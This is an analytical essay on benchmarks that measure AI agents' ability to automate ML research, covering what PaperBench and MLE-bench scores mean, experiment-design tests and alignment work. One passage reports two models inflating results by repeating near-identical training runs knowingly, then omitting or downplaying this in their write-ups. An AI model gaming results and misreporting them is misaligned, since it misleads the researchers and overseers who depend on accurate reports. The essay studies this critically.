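| Kimi K2.5 | 63.5 | *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | not named |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.7 | *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | not named |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.9 | *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | not named |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8 | Qwen | Claude Opus 4.6 |
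| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3 | Qwen | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8 | Qwen | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5 | Qwen | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0 | Qwen | Claude Opus 4.6 |

Qwen lists the 93.0% under "PaperBench" and names the version and the judge only in a note below the table. A reader who misses the note and remembers the 21.0% from 2025 could conclude that scores have more than quadrupled, but the closest earlier comparison is o1's 43.4%.

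Even so, agents have become much better at turning a paper into plausible code. Qwen's score rose from 64.8% to 93.0% between one model and the next under its own test conditions. Comparing scores from different sources is less reliable, because a stricter or more lenient judge could shift every score. Qwen does not report how often its judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agrees with human graders.

The ranking of the top models may also be unreliable. Qwen3.8-Max leads on Code-Dev, but it trails GPT-5.6 Sol by more than 16 points on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark in the same table. The two benchmarks may test different skills, or Code-Dev may no longer separate the best models well.

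Contamination is another possible cause. Almost all of the 20 papers have code online. Starace and colleagues thought in 2025 that the papers were too recent for this to matter much, but warned that later models might have learned the solutions in training, which the list of banned sites cannot prevent. Memorised code would help considerably, but it would not guarantee full marks, because the original code is often incomplete or contains bugs.

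None of the Code-Dev scores can be compared with the human baseline of 41.4%, because the humans also had to get their code running and match the papers' results, where they lost most of their points. The closest human figure is their 72.4% score on code requirements, but it covers only three papers, was judged by o3-mini, and came from people who also had to spend time running experiments.

Nor can a Code-Dev score be converted into a score on the full test. Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two for o1, with *r* = 0.48. The square of that is 0.23, so differences in o1's Code-Dev scores accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in its full scores. They also fitted a line to the data:

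full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

For a score of 93.0%, the line gives about 47%, which would be above the human baseline. But the line describes a single model from 2024 whose average was less than half of 93.0%, and there is no good reason to expect it to hold for Qwen3.8-Max. A model that writes better code may also be much better at running it, in which case 47% is too low.

Starace and colleagues themselves wrote that checking the code would be enough in principle, because truly correct code would produce the right results, but they considered it infeasible to be sure that code is correct without running it. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) takes a similarly strict view of evidence. In its procedure, the agent breaks a paper into targets, records its work on each, and may count a target as matched only after specified checks. The paper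 argues that the agent's own final message "is not enough evidence".

Cheaper versions are still useful for comparing methods under fixed conditions. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for example, uses a smaller "lite" set of Code-Dev papers, with o3-mini as the judge and a one-hour limit for the agents. At least three versions are therefore in use under the PaperBench name, besides the ten-paper version that OpenAI ran until it dropped the benchmark with GPT-5.4.

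### What the authors claim for it

Starace and colleagues call PaperBench "a demanding real-world test of ML R&D capabilities". They contrast it with Kaggle-based benchmarks, including MLE-bench, and say many Kaggle competitions are "dated and relatively simple ML challenges". At least eight of the 13 authors had worked on MLE-bench, so they were partly criticising their own earlier benchmark.

Calling PaperBench "demanding" was fair in 2025, when people with PhDs earned less than half the marks in 48 hours. The comparison with Kaggle is also fair, at least in subject matter, because several of the 20 papers are about language models, which are closer to the work of frontier laboratories than most Kaggle problems are. "Real-world" is more debatable, because the team carefully selected the papers and cleared up their ambiguities.

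Starace and colleagues make their broadest claim in the impact statement, where they suggest that a high score would point to "a non-trivial capacity to tackle real-world, open-ended ML research tasks". They are more careful in the abstract, which mentions only understanding agents' "AI engineering capabilities", and in the conclusion, where they concede that the benchmark "does not capture every aspect of real-world research". In the impact statement they also distinguish replicating a technique, which PaperBench tests, from refining and improving it, which PaperBench does not test. They expect the second ability to speed up AI development dangerously.

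The claim about open-ended research also depends on a high score on PaperBench itself. A score of 93.0% on Code-Dev doesn't meet that condition, because nobody has checked whether the model's code works.

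## What the two tests leave out, and whether it matters

Most machine-learning research projects involve five stages, though rarely in strict order: choosing a problem, forming an idea, designing experiments, building and running them, and judging what the results mean. Researchers often call the judgement that these stages require "taste". *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring taste in language models, separates choosing a problem from the "tactical" skills of designing experiments and interpreting ambiguous results.

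MLE-bench and PaperBench hand the agent different stages ready-made.

| Stage | MLE-bench | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | The competition supplies it | The paper supplies it |
| Forming an idea | The agent does it, but a known method will do | The paper supplies it |
| Designing experiments | The agent does it | The paper supplies most of it |
| Building and running them | The agent does it | The agent does it |
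| Judging the results | A fixed metric does most of it | The paper's findings show what to expect |

Building and running experiments is the only stage that both tests leave entirely to the agent. An agent replicating a published paper avoids most of the dead ends, because authors tend to leave out what they tried and dropped. The agent still needs some judgment to choose among its own Kaggle solutions or notice that a replication has gone wrong, but it never has to decide whether a result is interesting or whether the experiment was worth running.

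### The critics' case

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) objects that MLE-bench emphasises managing data pipelines, organising experiments and formatting submissions, which "may shift focus away from core machine learning understanding". It adds that MLE-bench gives the agent no baseline code, so a sound idea can fail because of a programming problem. The paper's own benchmark provides a working research codebase and asks for a better method in one of eight areas, such as privacy, fairness or learning from few examples. The agent therefore does less building and more forming of ideas, but FML-bench still supplies the problem, the data and the metric.

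PaperBench is open to a different complaint, that existing benchmarks often treat "reproducing known results as success", which makes it hard to evaluate real innovation. Wu makes this complaint in slides about *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which itself argues that existing benchmarks test narrow skills in simplified settings.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a broader criticism in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They place MLE-bench among many tests that automatically score an agent on a fixed metric. Of these, they consider MLS-Bench the closest to open-ended research, because its agents have to devise improvements to known methods. Even there, the agent can change only a narrow part of the code, and a program scores the result. An agent can raise a metric by making many small changes and keeping the ones that help, but Kirgis and colleagues argue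 that this won't help it choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognise that it should start over.

There is also reason to expect AI systems to do better on such tests than on research in general. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this training is harder when nobody can define success precisely or when success takes a long time to become apparent, as in choosing what to research next. Automatically scored benchmarks therefore cover the kind of work that is easiest to train for.

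Automatic scoring has the advantage that an agent can solve a problem in a way no human would. In *Measuring Data Science Automation*, Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi (2025) count MLE-bench among the tests that allow this, because it grades the final output. But they also found that tests of data science concentrate on goal-oriented work and mostly neglect open-ended exploration.

Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn, who helped write both OpenAI benchmarks and are now at P-Zero Research, introduced a new benchmark in October 2026. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) criticises MLE-bench for entangling taste with implementation. If an agent fails to win a medal, the score doesn't show whether it chose a bad experiment or wrote bad code for a good one.

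### Why engineering might be enough

Both OpenAI papers concede that their tests leave out part of research. Defenders can reply that automating engineering would matter even if agents never had an original idea, because engineering takes up so much of a researcher's time. Most participants in Epoch AI's August 2024 report, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, predicted that solving the engineering tests of the time would significantly accelerate AI R&D. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in his newsletter Import AI that better engineering would bring major changes, including firms that move faster and need less labour, even if AI systems hardly improved at research.

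Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. If engineering takes up a share *e* of a project's time, and agents make it *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − e + e/s)

Suppose engineering takes up 60% of a project's time and agents make it ten times faster. The whole project then goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant engineering would raise this only to 2.5, because the rest of the work would still take 40% of the original time. The whole project could go ten times as fast only if engineering took up at least 90% of the original time.

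A twofold or threefold speed-up would still be a serious matter for a safety policy. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026, according to which AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. An effect of that size doesn't require agents that can do research independently.

The formula is crude, though. It assumes that people go on doing the same work, but when engineering takes less effort, they can test ideas that were previously not worth trying. It also ignores the wait for training runs, which better code may not shorten much. And nobody outside the laboratories knows the right value of *e*. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they do not know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-specified metrics. If it depends mostly on improving metrics, MLE-bench covers more of what matters than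 its critics suggest.

This is a good defence of the tests as early warnings. It doesn't support the prediction in both papers that a model with a high score could probably do open-ended machine-learning work, because that depends on abilities the tests don't measure. By 2026 some models had scores high enough to test that prediction.

### Inventing a method

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both scored around 90% on the code-only version of PaperBench. Epoch AI asked the same two models to invent a post-training technique, a way of improving a language model after its main training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave each model a goal, a starting codebase, a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 GPU-hours, but no internet access. Each model had to come up with an idea, implement it, analyse the results and keep trying until it succeeded or gave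 up.

The team compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the recent paper it came from. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar training times it achieved 15%, and even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

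Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score well by chance. Their reasoning showed that they knew the effect this would have. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

Besides lacking ideas, the models had trouble implementing a known method. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments with negative results. PaperBench's code-only version could easily miss this weakness because it grades code without running it.

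The study's only target is SDPO, a human idea that worked well enough to publish. Many human researchers would probably also fail to match it with 3,000 GPU-hours. The result is good evidence that a high replication score does not guarantee a useful new method, but weaker evidence about how far the models are from a typical researcher.

### Answering an open question

Kirgis and colleagues supplied less, giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. Each agent had six days, including a 24-hour extension, along with $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and access to the web. It had to write a paper good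 enough for a leading conference, and the original papers' authors graded the result.

The engineering went better than most people involved had expected. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand thought an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents repaired their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. They needed human help only for matters such as credentials and a bug in the scaffold. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

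The agents' first ideas were less of a problem than how they tested them. The original researchers said that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

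The agents consulted AI reviewers over many rounds, and the reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running the better experiments they needed. These are failures to judge what a result means, which MLE-bench's Kaggle metrics and PaperBench's published findings largely settle in advance.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way over months, while the agents had six days. But lack of time is a poor explanation for the agents' failures, because both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's Codex scaffold, produced nearly all the same failures.

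### Choosing the next experiment

The most favourable evidence for the prediction comes from TasteVal, which isolates experiment design. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The model then decides what to try next. It has 40 hours on one H100 processor for each of eight tasks, which include selecting training data and fine-tuning models.

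Human experts did the same tasks with the same coding agent. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the computing time that each side needs:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach a score / model's GPU hours to reach the same score

If an expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it was probably better than the experts, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. The study's 24 experts were spread over the eight tasks, so Opus 5.5 was competing with the best of about three people on each. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the humans.

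Jaffe and Sherburn still supply the problem, the data, a clear score and a capable programmer. They hid the score on four of the tasks to see how much it matters. The multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts had seen their scores. Still, the critics would expect a drop.

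The models also had trouble judging results. The people who made the strongest attempts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

None of the 540 submissions from 18 models contained a component that was new to the literature, and no human submission did either. Of the human submissions, 20% followed existing recipes, 72% combined known components and 8% modified a known component. The tasks evidently did not require invention, so they cannot show whether people are better at it than models.

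*rTaste* (2026) comes a little closer to testing whether an agent can choose what to study. It gives an agent a published paper to start from and asks it to propose five inexpensive experiments and forecast whether each will meet a set threshold. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed most of the experiments that were non-obvious and went beyond the paper. Teams of agents did not, on average, do measurably better than a single agent. Three language models audited the results, and their judgment may be imperfect.

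The evidence is less favourable on choosing problems. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals from AI agents with the papers that human researchers later published in four areas. The agents fell well short of the human communities, and generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap. This comparison assumes that what people chose to publish is a good guide to what was worth doing, so an agent would get no credit for spotting an important problem that everyone else had ignored.

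The prediction therefore holds up best where "open-ended" means that the agent can choose how to reach a measurable goal. The best models can now compete with experts on that kind of work. Agents do much worse when they have to find a new method or decide for themselves whether they have answered a question.

### Alignment research

Chan et al. and Starace et al. both expect that automating research could also speed up work on alignment. Much alignment work is empirical and closely resembles the tasks in their benchmarks. For example, a researcher might change how a model is trained and measure how often it then misbehaves. One TasteVal task is about making models resist hostile prompts.

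Kirgis and colleagues list another example, an automated project on weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one. Researchers use this as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The project's researchers reported that its agents did better than a limited human baseline. A program could score the agents because the researchers already knew the right answers. People supervising more capable systems may not know the answers, and no score on the experiment can show whether it is a good stand-in for that situation.

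Even empirical safety work can be too open-ended for an agent. The personas question came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, and the agent ran all the experiments without answering it. It did find that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make the model misbehave more broadly, which interested the researchers.

The benchmarks are further from testing conceptual work, such as deciding what would count as evidence that a model is not hiding its aims, or finding the gap in an argument that a system is safe. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes two relevant tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

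People also find such judgements difficult. Anthropic built TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for empirical safety research, to test whether models prefer the same proposals as experienced researchers. It estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, while the best model, Fable 5, scored 60%. One reader objected that the researchers had discussed and revised their ratings, while the models could not. The reply conceded this, and also that the researchers had agreed no better than chance before the discussion, but defended giving models more time to reason as the fairer way to help them. If experts need a discussion to agree on which experiments are promising, it will be hard to build a reliable score for conceptual arguments, which may involve no experiment at all.

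AI reviewers could help if checking an argument is easier than producing one. Kirgis and colleagues see a hint of this in their results, because the AI reviews recognised many of the two papers' faults. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

Agents might therefore speed up the measurable parts of AI research well before they help much with the conceptual parts of alignment. This would benefit empirical safety work, but also work on making models more capable, much of which already has a clear metric to improve.
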